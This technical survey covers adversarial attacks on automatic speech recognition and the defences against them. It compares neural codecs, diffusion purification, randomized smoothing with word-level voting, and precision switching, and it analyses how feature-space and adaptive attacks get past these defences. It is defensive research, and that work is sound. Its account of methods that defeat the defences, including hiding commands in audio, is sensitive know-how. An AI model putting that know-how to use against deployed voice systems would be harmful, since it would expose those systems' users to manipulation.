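A neural codec compresses audio with a neural network. Its encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a stored list, called a codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the remaining error, and so on. The decoder rebuilds the waveform from the sum of the chosen entries. Using fewer codebooks removes more of the attacker's noise but also more of the fine detail in the speech.

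In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) put three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 and ran three untargeted attacks of 100 steps each. Ordinary PGD did not account for the codec. BPDA with expectation over transformation (EOT) treated the entire codec as the identity function when computing gradients, and averaged over eight slightly noisy copies of the input. SoftVQ-PGD replaced the quantizer with a smooth approximation.

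The researchers used LibriSpeech recordings scaled to a peak of 1, with 1,000 recordings for PGD and 500 for the other two attacks. Without a codec, PGD raised Whisper's WER from 5.3% to 6.8% at a cap of 0.0001 and to 96% at 0.02. Uniform random noise at 0.02 raised it only to 6.1%. The attacked audio had a PESQ score of 4.6 at the lowest cap, 4.1 at 0.001 and 1.6 at 0.02, so the strongest attacks made the audio sound poor.

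Each pair in the next table gives the WER for Whisper first and wav2vec 2.0 second. The top row shows ordinary PGD throughout, since there is no codec to adapt to.

| Processing | PGD, cap 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.02 | PESQ (PGD on Whisper, cap 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 38.5 / 10.1% | 76.8 / 17.4% | 82.1 / 23.2% | 95.5 / 34.1% | 4.12 |
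| MP3 | 19.6 / 17.5% | 59.2 / 21.5% | 104.7 / 24.2% | 107.5 / 30.1% | 1.50 |
| Opus | 19.2 / 16.7% | 21.9 / 21.9% | 32.6 / 29.9% | 55.1 / 47.0% | 1.39 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 / 5.7% | 7.1 / 6.9% | 11.2 / 10.0% | 24.7 / 18.8% | 2.47 |
| DAC | 11.1 / 6.3% | 7.0 / 5.7% | 8.7 / 7.8% | 16.1 / 14.2% | 2.93 |
| Mimi | 8.9 / 5.2% | 7.0 / 5.2% | 10.8 / 7.8% | 23.2 / 13.5% | 3.33 |

The neural codecs seem to do very well here, and they preserve the sound better than MP3 and Opus (the codec in many internet calls) at similar or higher bitrates. MP3 and Opus even raised wav2vec 2.0's WER under the quietest attack in the table, because the compression damaged the speech.

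But the BPDA figures can't be a valid measure of robustness. Against Whisper with any of the neural codecs, the adaptive BPDA attack with a perturbation cap of 0.005 did less damage than ordinary PGD with a cap of 0.001. An attacker who knows about a codec can always ignore it, so a competent adaptive attack with a larger cap should do at least as much damage as PGD. Prescott and colleagues also found that the BPDA attack's loss barely changed during optimization.

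SoftVQ-PGD gives the attacker a more accurate gradient. If $r$ is the vector to quantize and $e_j$ are the codebook entries, the attack uses a weighted average of the entries instead of the nearest one:

$$\tilde Q(r)=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_i\exp(-\|r-e_i\|^2/\tau)} .$$

With two entries, 0.3 and 0.4, and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.002, an input of 0.34 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of 0.327. Raising the input to 0.345 raises the output to 0.338, whereas ordinary quantization would give 0.3 both times. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$ so that the average gets closer to the nearest entry. The final test always uses the real codec.

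At a cap of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the most errors of the three attacks, especially with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had often seemed best under ordinary PGD, but that advantage largely vanished under SoftVQ-PGD. The results also left little reason to rely on the low error rates under BPDA. SoftVQ-PGD may not be the strongest possible attack, because the researchers used the same temperature schedule for every codec without tuning it.

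Their ordinary PGD attack may also be weak. At a cap of 0.02, it raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to only 34%. Olivier and Raj reached 80% or more on similar models with quieter noise computed on a different copy of the model.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing random noise in many small steps. Wu and colleagues use one as a purifier in a system called AudioPure. It first adds random noise $z$ to the incoming audio,

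$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z,$$

where $\bar\alpha_n$ gets smaller as the number of steps $n$ grows. The diffusion model then removes noise for the same number of steps. The random noise drowns out the attacker's, and the model fills in what clean speech would probably have sounded like. AudioPure uses three steps by default, out of the 200 that the model would take to generate speech from pure noise.

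All of AudioPure's tests were on keyword classification rather than transcription. In the main tests, the classifier had to recognize one spoken digit in a recording of about a second. The adversarial perturbation was limited to 0.002 per sample or to an $L_2$ norm of 0.253, and the white-box attacks were computed through the purifier as well as the classifier. The table gives accuracy.

| Defense | No attack | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-100, $L_2$ budget | Black-box attack |
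|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |

AudioPure did better than adversarial training under the white-box attacks, particularly with the $L_2$ budget, which the adversarial training had not included. Under black-box attacks, adversarial training was 6 points better in this table, although the paper claims an advantage for AudioPure there too.

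Wu and colleagues checked their attack more carefully than most. They ran PGD for up to 150 steps and found that accuracy leveled off after about 70. Because the purifier is random, they also averaged gradients over several runs, which barely changed the result. They computed the gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing intermediate results. This method may be inaccurate when the purifier takes only three steps, so ordinary backpropagation through those steps would be a useful check.

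The best number of cleaning steps depends on the strength of the attack. Under PGD-10 with the perturbation capped at 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one cleaning step and 67% with ten, because the extra steps add noise that also destroys more of the speech. At a cap of 0.016, one step gave no protection and five gave 69% accuracy. With five steps, accuracy dropped to 42% at a cap of 0.03 and to zero at 0.05.

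Following Joshi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also trained a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier. It reached only 41% under PGD-70, but they tuned it on adaptive attacks for just 1,000 updates.

Transcription is harder to protect than digit recognition. If a purifier blurs a consonant, "seven" may still sound unlike any other digit, but the same blur can change a word in a sentence. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a later system, WavePurifier, extends diffusion purification to longer utterances.

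### Purification compared with adversarial training

Purification, like adversarial training, reduces accuracy on clean speech. The vocoder alone raised the word error rate on clean speech by about 20% for Espresso and 29% for DeepSpeech, and Dompteur at its strongest setting raised it by a third. Adversarial fine-tuning raised it by about 10% in Joshi and colleagues' experiment and by 29% to 42% in Nafez and colleagues'.

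A purifier adds a delay to every recording, while an adversarially trained recognizer runs as fast as an ordinary one. AudioPure increased the processing time for a one-second clip from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, which is too slow for most voice assistants. On a server processor, WaveGuard's mel method took 0.6 seconds and DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds. WaveGuard also requires a second transcription, which has to run in parallel with the first to avoid doubling the wait. Dompteur's filters add almost no delay.

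Purifiers usually take much less compute to train than adversarially trained recognizers. Wu and colleagues used an existing diffusion model for the digits, and Prescott and colleagues used public codecs without training. Dompteur requires training a recognizer from scratch, but without the repeated attack steps that make adversarial training several times slower.

None of these transcription experiments includes an adversarially trained recognizer. The closest comparison is between DeepSpeech with the vocoder and the hybrid recognizer that Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned on PGD-7. Both tests used the first 100 utterances of the same LibriSpeech collection, and in both the attacker had full knowledge of the defense. Under PGD-7 with a cap of 0.01, the gains were about equal: the vocoder and noise training lowered DeepSpeech's WER from 98% to 77%, and fine-tuning lowered the hybrid's from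 64% to 40%. Under longer attacks, the vocoder's gain shrank to 5 points, while the gain from fine-tuning was 29. The two tests used different recognizers and different longer attacks, but the attack on the fine-tuned hybrid had more steps.

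## Random noise and voting at inference

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a recording, whereas a purifier is meant to remove the attacker's noise. The defender makes several copies of the recording, adds fresh noise to each, runs the recognizer on all of them and combines the outputs. The random noise is usually much stronger than a quiet attack and can drown it out, while combining the outputs recovers some of the accuracy lost to the noise. For classifiers, the method also has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker searches for harmful noise.

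### The guarantee for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when random noise $\eta$ changes the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

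Each audio sample (or pixel) gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common class has a probability of at least $p>1/2$, then $g$ returns the same class for every $x+\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99.

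The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points around $x$, which an attack $\delta$ moves as a whole. If the defender knows only that 90% of the original cloud falls in the correct class, the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and $1.28\sigma$ from $x$. Moving the cloud toward this boundary by $\sigma$ leaves 61% of it on the correct side, and moving it by $1.28\sigma$ leaves exactly half. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary is worse, so the guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack within the radius, even if the attacker knows the defense.

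The defender can't compute $p$ exactly and must estimate it from samples. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for its probability, with a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the defender can only conclude that $p\ge 0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the radius to $0.38\sigma$ with 16 copies, $1.5\sigma$ with 100 and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

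The classifier also has to work well in noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images.

### One hundred copies, one hundred transcripts

The method applies directly to audio tasks with one label per recording. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, smoothing combined with a vocoder kept average speaker identification accuracy at 93% under adaptive attacks, compared with 52% for the undefended system.

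Speech recognizers do not choose from a short list of labels, which makes it hard to vote on their outputs. Olivier and Raj found in 2021 that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable recognizers and noise 15 dB weaker than the speech. When every transcript is different, voting between whole sentences is little better than picking one at random.

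With noise of $\sigma=0.01$, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 27%, so it got about 73% of the words right. If its errors were independent, it would transcribe a 20-word sentence perfectly in only about one of every 540 noisy copies. The correct sentence might still be the most common one, but finding it by voting would take thousands of copies.

Olivier and Raj tried the sentence vote anyway, with 100 copies. The WER stayed at 27% for $\sigma=0.01$ and rose from 63% to 69% for $\sigma=0.02$. Averaging the raw scores of the CTC output before decoding helped slightly, lowering the rates to 25% and 62%. They were wary of averaging because an attack can produce extremely high scores, so a few badly affected copies could outweigh the others.

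### Noise training, filtering and word votes

The researchers fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 for one epoch on speech with Gaussian noise as strong as the noise added at recognition. As an alternative for developers who can't retrain the model, they passed each noisy copy through an older speech enhancement filter, which estimates the signal-to-noise ratio and suppresses what is probably noise. This filter worked better than SEGAN, a neural network for speech enhancement, probably because SEGAN had learned to remove real background sounds rather than Gaussian noise.

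The last part is a vote on individual words. The US standards institute NIST introduced ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction) in 1997 to combine transcripts from different recognizers. Olivier and Raj used it to combine 16 transcripts from the same recognizer.

Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen light off", and three noisy copies give these transcripts:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
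|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | please | turn | the | chicken | light | off |
| Copy B | please | turn | (none) | kitchen | light | of |
| Copy C | police | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |
| Vote | please | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |

ROVER starts with transcript A and aligns B to it with the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions. It leaves a gap in slot 3 of B, since otherwise "kitchen" would line up with "the". It then aligns C with the result and picks the most common entry in each slot, counting a gap as a candidate. All three transcripts contain errors and no two are the same, so a vote on whole sentences would end in a three-way tie, but voting word by word gives the correct sentence.

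ROVER also uses when each word occurs, which DeepSpeech 2 provides through its CTC alignment. For a transformer with an attention decoder, Olivier and Raj used a less precise method, matching each word to the piece of audio with the highest attention score.

The table shows the WER on unattacked speech from LibriSpeech's test-clean set. Without added noise, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% and the transformer 5.7%.

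| System | Noise σ = 0.01 | Noise σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, one copy | 27% | 63% |
| + 16 votes | 20% | 50% |
| + filter | 17% | 33% |
| + filter, 16 votes | 14% | 26% |
| + noise training | 11% | 16% |
| + noise training, 16 votes | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, one copy | 12% | 35% |
| + filter, 16 votes | 8.1% | 15% |

Noise training removed 16 of the 17 points that the weaker noise had added to the WER, and voting lowered it by another 2 points. Adding the filter to noise training didn't help.

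Without noise training, voting over 16 noisy copies only cut the WER from 27% to 20%, and 32 copies also gave 20%. If the errors in different copies were independent, 16 votes should have cut the WER to below 5%. Most of the errors must therefore recur in many of the copies, probably because the noise covers the same quiet sounds each time.

### Attacks averaged over the noise

Random noise makes an attacker's gradients less reliable, so Olivier and Raj averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies at every step. They used a straight-through gradient for the filter. With the stronger noise and an SNR limit of 35 dB, the defended recognizer's WER was 34% under the averaged attack and 29% under the ordinary one.

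The next table gives the WER of DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings under 50-step untargeted PGD. Olivier and Raj counted any WER above 100% as 100%. The last column shows the average SNR of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which has no fixed budget.

| System | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
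| σ = 0.01, noise training, one copy | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% | 100% | 14 dB |
| σ = 0.01, noise training, 16 votes | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 100% | 14 dB |
| σ = 0.01, filter, 16 votes | 20% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% | 10 dB |
| σ = 0.02, noise training, one copy | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 100% | 8 dB |
| σ = 0.02, noise training, 16 votes | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% | 8 dB |
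| σ = 0.02, filter, 16 votes | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 83% | 5 dB |

At 30 dB, the defenses halve the WER, but voting contributes almost nothing to this. With noise training, one copy and 16 copies give nearly the same results at every attack strength. This is probably because the averaged attack is designed to cause errors whatever the random noise is, so the same errors appear in most copies and voting can't remove them.

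Doubling the defender's noise doesn't help against untargeted attacks at 30 dB either, and it makes the transcripts of clean speech worse. It helps more against the targeted attack. Olivier and Raj report that an attacker needs perturbations ten times larger to get even a partial transcription of the target sentence. That factor is about right for $\sigma=0.02$, where the drop from 27 dB to 8 or 5 dB means 9 to 13 times the amplitude. For $\sigma=0.01$, the factor is only 4.5 to 7. With noise training, they got more than half of the gain in decibels even without adding noise at recognition.

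"Partial" understates the attack's success, since the transcript matched the attacker's sentence almost completely, with a target WER between 4% and 8%. But the noise was plainly audible, so the defense is useful against someone who wants to hide a command in a recording that people will listen to.

Olivier and Raj's abstract describes their strongest defense as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise, which overstates its robustness to untargeted attacks. Under untargeted attacks at 35 dB, within the range they later called imperceptible, the best WER in the table is 30%, about three times the rate without an attack.

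The small differences in the table may not mean much, because another table in the paper has different WERs for the same 100 unattacked recordings. The WER there is 31% instead of 36% for the system in the last row, and 11% instead of 9% for noise training with 16 votes. The ablation also covers only DeepSpeech 2. Olivier and Raj tested the transformer only with untargeted attacks, because they knew of no available targeted attack for it.

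### A guarantee for transcripts

Olivier and Raj also conclude that their defense is "to some extent" provably robust. Their proof reduces transcription to a classification problem with two classes. They choose a sentence $s$, which in practice is the voted transcript, and a tolerance $k$. Each noisy copy then either gives a transcript with a WER below $k$ relative to $s$ or it doesn't. Applying Cohen and colleagues' theorem to these two classes gives

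$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\eta),s)<k\big]\ge p>\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta+\eta),s)<k\big]>\tfrac12$$

for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

For an eight-word sentence, a tolerance of 25% allows one wrong word. If 90% of the noisy copies stay within this tolerance, more than half still will after any attack with a norm below $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee also applies when the recording received has already been attacked. If the original lies within the radius, most noisy copies of it would also have given nearly the same sentence.

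The guarantee doesn't ensure that $s$ is what the speaker said, because a recognizer that consistently transcribes a word incorrectly can get a certificate for the wrong sentence. The guarantee also applies to the transcript of one random copy, not to the result of a ROVER vote on the attacked recording.

A bigger problem is the size of the radius. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.9$, it is 0.0128. The 10-second example utterance from earlier has a norm of 20, so the guarantee covers only attacks with an SNR of at least

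$$20\log_{10}\frac{20}{0.0128}\approx 64\ \text{dB}.$$

Noise this weak, spread evenly over 160,000 samples, changes each sample by about 0.00003, or one step on the scale of a 16-bit audio file. An attack at 30 dB has a norm of 0.63, 49 times the radius.

More agreement between the copies wouldn't close this gap. Even if all 100,000 copies stayed within the tolerance, the guarantee would reach down only to about 54 dB. Stronger noise wouldn't close it either, because guaranteeing robustness to a 30 dB attack at $p=0.9$ would require $\sigma=0.49$. Noise that strong would have ten times the amplitude of the speech, and no recognizer could make out the words.

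The gap arises because random noise spreads over every dimension of the recording. Its total norm is about $\sigma\sqrt{160{,}000}=400\sigma$, while the certified attack has a norm of $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee for this utterance therefore covers only attacks 50 dB quieter than the defender's noise, whatever the value of $\sigma$. This is a worst-case limit for any recognizer with the same value of $p$. A real recognizer can resist much louder attacks, as the PGD results show, but that evidence is experimental and the proof doesn't cover those attacks.

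Olivier and Raj did not compute certificates for actual recordings because tens of thousands of passes per sentence would have taken too long. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) computed them for classifiers in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, using 10,000 copies per recording. At $\sigma=0.01$, the median certified radius was 0.032 for both spoken keywords and environmental sounds, which corresponds to an SNR of 72 dB for the keywords and 79 dB for the environmental sounds.

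The radius is the largest that 10,000 copies can certify, so on a typical recording every copy got the same label. The keyword recordings last one second and the others five, which accounts for the entire 7 dB difference. The published figures also imply that Park and colleagues scaled their recordings to an RMS amplitude of 1, which makes noise with $\sigma=0.01$ much weaker relative to the signal than in the transcription experiments.

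Ordinary audio processing can also change what a certificate covers. If the software limits noisy samples to the range from −1 to 1 before recognition, the guarantee applies to the limiter and the classifier together, not to the classifier alone. In the keyword test at $\sigma=0.0025$, this step changed the audio about 270 times as much as the random noise did, and the share of recordings with a correct, certified label fell from 92% to 80%. If the noise is added to log-mel features instead of the waveform, the guarantee covers only limited changes to the features, and an attacker who edits the waveform isn't bound by that limit. Park and colleagues therefore recommend reporting where the noise is added and how loud the recording is, along with the radius.

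### Noise shaped like a hidden attack

Gaussian smoothing adds equally strong noise at all times and frequencies. *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise* (Mendes and Hogan, 2020) instead adds noise at the times and frequencies where masked attacks hide their perturbations.

They compute the masking threshold $\theta_x$ of the incoming audio as Qin and colleagues do. For each window and frequency, they then draw a random amplitude

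$$\max\{0,\ n\},\qquad n\sim\mathcal N\big(3k\theta_x,\ (k\theta_x)^2\big),$$

and add it to the amplitude of the audio without changing the phase. The mean is three standard deviations above zero, so the draw is almost never negative. With $k=1/6$, nearly all of the noise falls between zero and the threshold, where a masked attack would also be.

They tested one noisy copy, without a vote, on Qin and colleagues' attacks against Lingvo.

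| Defense | Benign WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 6.4% | 14.6% | 132% |
| Quantization | 4.9% | 10.0% | 135% |
| Shaped noise | 3.1% | 19.4% | 135% |

All three defenses kept the attacker's sentences out of the transcripts. The shaped noise did the least damage to clean speech but was the worst at recovering the speaker's words.

None of these attacks accounted for the defense, so the table is weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against an informed attacker. Quantization has the lowest ground-truth WER in the table, but adaptive attacks on WaveGuard defeated it with quiet noise. Mendes and Hogan expected random noise to hold up better and suggested averaging over it as a future test. They also acknowledged that attackers could move their noise to frequencies people can hear, though this would make the attack noticeable.

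Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to this design. It assumes the noise has the same strength for every input, but here the strength depends on the incoming audio, which the attacker has already changed.

Both kinds of noise trade accuracy for protection. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for networks that clean up speech. Gaussian noise protected them reasonably well, but only when it was strong enough to hurt their normal performance. The attacker in that test also didn't adapt to the noise.

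### Changing the numerical precision

In March 2026, Pizarro and colleagues proposed a way to add randomness without changing the audio. Their method, precision-varying prediction, changes how finely the recognizer rounds its internal calculations. For each recording, the system randomly picks one of three number formats available on graphics cards. FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, FP16 about three, and BF16 slightly fewer. The method needs no retraining and only one pass through the network.

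Such rounding errors are too small to change the transcription of ordinary speech. A targeted attack that keeps reducing its noise probably ends with barely enough to succeed, so a tiny numerical change can undo it.

Changing the numerical format barely raised the word error rate (WER) on clean speech. Whisper's WER stayed at 2.0% in every format. The main exception was a recurrent attention model trained in FP16, whose WER rose from 2.9% to 3.8% with random formats.

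The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings and computed the noise in the format used in training. The table gives target WER for the models trained in FP32.

| Recognizer | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | Random format | Attacker's exact sentence, random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, CTC | 0% | 6% | 26% | 11% | 61% |
| Recurrent, attention | 0% | 22% | 34% | 19% | 59% |
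| Transformer | 0% | 25% | 44% | 24% | 69% |
| Whisper | 0% | 79% | 66% | 47% | 56% |

Even an attacker who knew nothing of the defense made the model output the exact target sentence more than half the time. One time in three, the defense randomly picks the format that the attacker used, and the attack then works as if there were no defense. Pizarro and colleagues report word error rate (WER) only against the attacker's target sentence, so it is unclear how often the model transcribed the speaker's words correctly when the attack failed.

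An attacker who knows about the defense can average the loss over all three formats. Gaussian noise can't be covered completely in this way because it is different every time. After 1,000 steps, this attack succeeded on every recording. Against three CTC models trained on German speech, its noise was only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than that of the ordinary attack. The defense, which the researchers describe as "free", therefore gives almost no protection against an informed attacker.

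They also used the formats to detect attacks, by transcribing a recording in all three and flagging it if the transcripts differed. Against the informed attack, this detector did no better than guessing. Combining it with an older detector, which measures how uncertain the recognizer is about each token, worked better. The attacker could still make one version of the combination do no better than guessing, but only by making the noise about as loud as the speech (a segmental SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB), which a listener would notice immediately.

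### The cost of sixteen passes

According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the main weakness of randomized smoothing is the time needed for prediction and certification. Certifying one 10-second utterance with 100,000 copies would mean transcribing 278 hours of audio.

Sixteen copies are far more practical. They usually fit on a graphics card as one batch, so the user doesn't wait 16 times as long. ROVER takes little time with 16 transcripts, but its running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 impractical.

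The total computation for voting still grows with every recording, whereas adversarial training is done once. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, or equally long when it computes gradients only for the audio, one epoch of PGD-7 on 960 hours of speech takes as much computation as transcribing the collection 17 times. An epoch of noise training takes as much as transcribing it three times, so the difference equals transcribing 13,440 hours of speech. Voting adds 15 passes per recording and uses up this difference after about 900 hours of speech, or about 10,700 hours if ten epochs of adversarial training are compared with one of noise training. A busy transcription service would pass either mark quickly, while a device that handles a few commands a day might never do so.

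The experiments suggest an option that needs less compute than either. Once DeepSpeech 2 had trained on noise, a single noisy copy did as well under attack as 16, and it takes no more compute than ordinary recognition. WER on clean speech rises by about 2 points at $\sigma=0.01$. Under untargeted attacks of 50 steps, this version had a WER of 46% at 30 dB and 57% at 25 dB. Nafez and colleagues' adversarially trained models had 54% to 62% at 27 dB. The recognizers and languages are too different to rank the two defenses, but the figures are close enough that a developer should try one epoch of noise training before using the extra compute that PGD requires.

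## Attacks that fall outside the trained budget

Noise training and PGD training both prepare a recognizer for sounds added to the recording. Even a perfect solution to the objective of Mądry and colleagues would not guarantee robustness to changes outside the budget $\mathcal{S}$. An attacker can go outside the budget by making the noise louder, as Joshi and colleagues did, or by changing the speech in a way the budget doesn't cover.

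Budgets on the waveform exclude many changes that nobody would notice. If a 1 kHz tone is delayed by one sample, or 0.06 milliseconds, the difference between the delayed and original tones has 39% of the original's amplitude, which gives an SNR of 8 dB. A 30 dB budget would allow a delay of only about a twelfth of a sample. An attacker who can slightly shift or regenerate the speech can therefore make many changes that sound harmless but lie far outside the budget.

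### Changing speech features instead of samples

In June 2026, Liao and colleagues described an attack that regenerates the speech. A pretrained encoder, WavLM-Large, turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors. The attack changes these vectors slightly, and a vocoder called HiFi-GAN generates new audio from them:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_F\le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|_F .$$

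Here $E$ is the encoder, $V$ is the vocoder, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The change can be up to a tenth as large as the features. The attack takes 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely on a surrogate recognizer. Penalties discourage abrupt jumps between frames and unusual energy above 6 kHz. The encoder and vocoder weights stay fixed.

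The vocoder generates every sample anew, so the timing of the waves may not exactly match the original. Regenerating the audio does little harm to recognition by itself. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that rewards errors, the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings.

### Four adversarially trained versions of Whisper

For the English tests, Liao and colleagues computed every attack on a surrogate, the public Whisper-small, using 999 LibriSpeech recordings. They then gave the same attacked audio to four adversarially trained versions of the model. One used standard adversarial training with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other three are called "decoding trajectory", "dynamic margin weighting" and "translation-invariant". The table gives word error rates (WERs).

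| Attack | Undefended | Standard | Decoding trajectory | Dynamic margin weighting | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70% | 5.86% | 5.81% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13% | 9.61% | 9.80% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.98% | 16.86% | 16.85% |
| Same, with gradients from nearby points | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91% | 34.48% | 39.14% |
| Muting prefix | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.09% | 5.94% | 6.04% |
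| SlothSpeech (a denial-of-service attack) | 39.50% | 9.38% | 8.71% | 9.26% | 9.38% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23% | 70.61% | 70.63% |

Standard adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from PGD and the muting prefix, but it lowered the WER under the feature attack by only 4 points. The best of the four versions lowered it by 8 points.

The low figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The noise was computed on the undefended model, so the first column shows white-box attacks, while the other four show attacks transferred to models with different weights. An attacker with the defended weights would compute new noise for them. In white-box tests by Joshi and colleagues, a fine-tuned recognizer still had a WER of 69%.

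Results from transferred attacks can be misleading, as the muting prefix shows. The prefix stopped working completely after adversarial training, even though ordinary PGD training doesn't cover a short sound placed before the recording. But these prefixes don't transfer between Whisper models, so the change in weights alone may have disabled it. Liao and colleagues did not include an ordinarily fine-tuned copy of Whisper-small as a control, which would have helped test this explanation.

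The high figures are stronger evidence. An attacker who has the defended weights can still use the same audio files, so the 71% is a lower limit on the damage they could do. These models are clearly vulnerable to the feature attack.

Some of the feature attack's advantage over PGD on the defended models may come from better transfer rather than from leaving the waveform budget. The feature attack transfers well to undefended models, with a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on a HuBERT CTC model and 42% on a Wav2Vec2 CTC model. Results for the PGD variant that uses gradients from nearby points support this explanation. This variant adds noise to the waveform, as PGD does, but is designed to depend less on the surrogate, and it left the defended models with WERs of 30% to 39%. Computing both kinds of attack on the defended weights would separate the effect of transfer from the effect of leaving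 the budget.

Liao and colleagues also say little about the defenses. For translation invariance they cite a paper about attacks, and they don't give the number of attack steps or the budget used in training. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether the PGD test noise, capped at 0.02 per sample, was within it.

Because no formula converts a cap on samples into a limit on features, Liao and colleagues chose the most damaging settings for each attack that kept three automatic quality scores above 2.5. On one of these, NISQA, which runs from 1 to 5, the original speech scored 3.71, the feature attack 3.53, PGD 3.09 and PGD with momentum 2.52. The feature attack did more damage to the defended models with less loss of quality by this measure. But such scores depend only on the recording being rated, not on how closely it matches the original, which favors a vocoder designed to produce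 natural speech.

The attack is also only untargeted. The experiments don't show whether small feature changes could make a recognizer write a chosen sentence.

### Purifiers and Mandarin speech

The same audio files went through four defenses that process the input or combine several outputs. "PVP vote" is presumably a vote across the number formats in Pizarro and colleagues' precision-varying prediction. Each cell gives the WER on LibriSpeech, then the character error rate on the Mandarin dataset AISHELL-1.

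| Attack | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 / 10.03% | 6.76 / 7.74% | 6.17 / 27.67% | 4.80 / 5.75% |
| PGD | 16.28 / 26.30% | 15.47 / 12.67% | 8.38 / 26.71% | 45.62 / 64.27% |
| PGD with momentum | 39.24 / 51.71% | 32.25 / 59.45% | 27.33 / 33.49% | 76.11 / 74.18% |
| Same, with gradients from nearby points | 42.04 / 43.38% | 55.36 / 57.13% | 42.38 / 43.73% | 78.34 / 79.82% |
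| Muting prefix | 7.52 / 6.74% | 7.62 / 6.89% | 6.80 / 5.96% | 79.52 / 75.24% |
| SlothSpeech | 14.88 / 36.04% | 14.98 / 31.92% | 8.70 / 20.24% | 28.47 / 54.29% |
| Feature attack | 68.39 / 72.10% | 57.03 / 70.34% | 70.86 / 69.92% | 78.60 / 75.31% |

None of the attacks accounted for the purifier, so the low figures again show resistance only to attackers who don't know about it. The feature attack succeeded even without adapting to the purifier. AudioPure's failure makes sense because its diffusion model removes whatever doesn't sound like clean speech, so it has little reason to remove the vocoder's clean-sounding output. With WaveGuard on English, however, the best waveform attack was almost as harmful as the feature attack.

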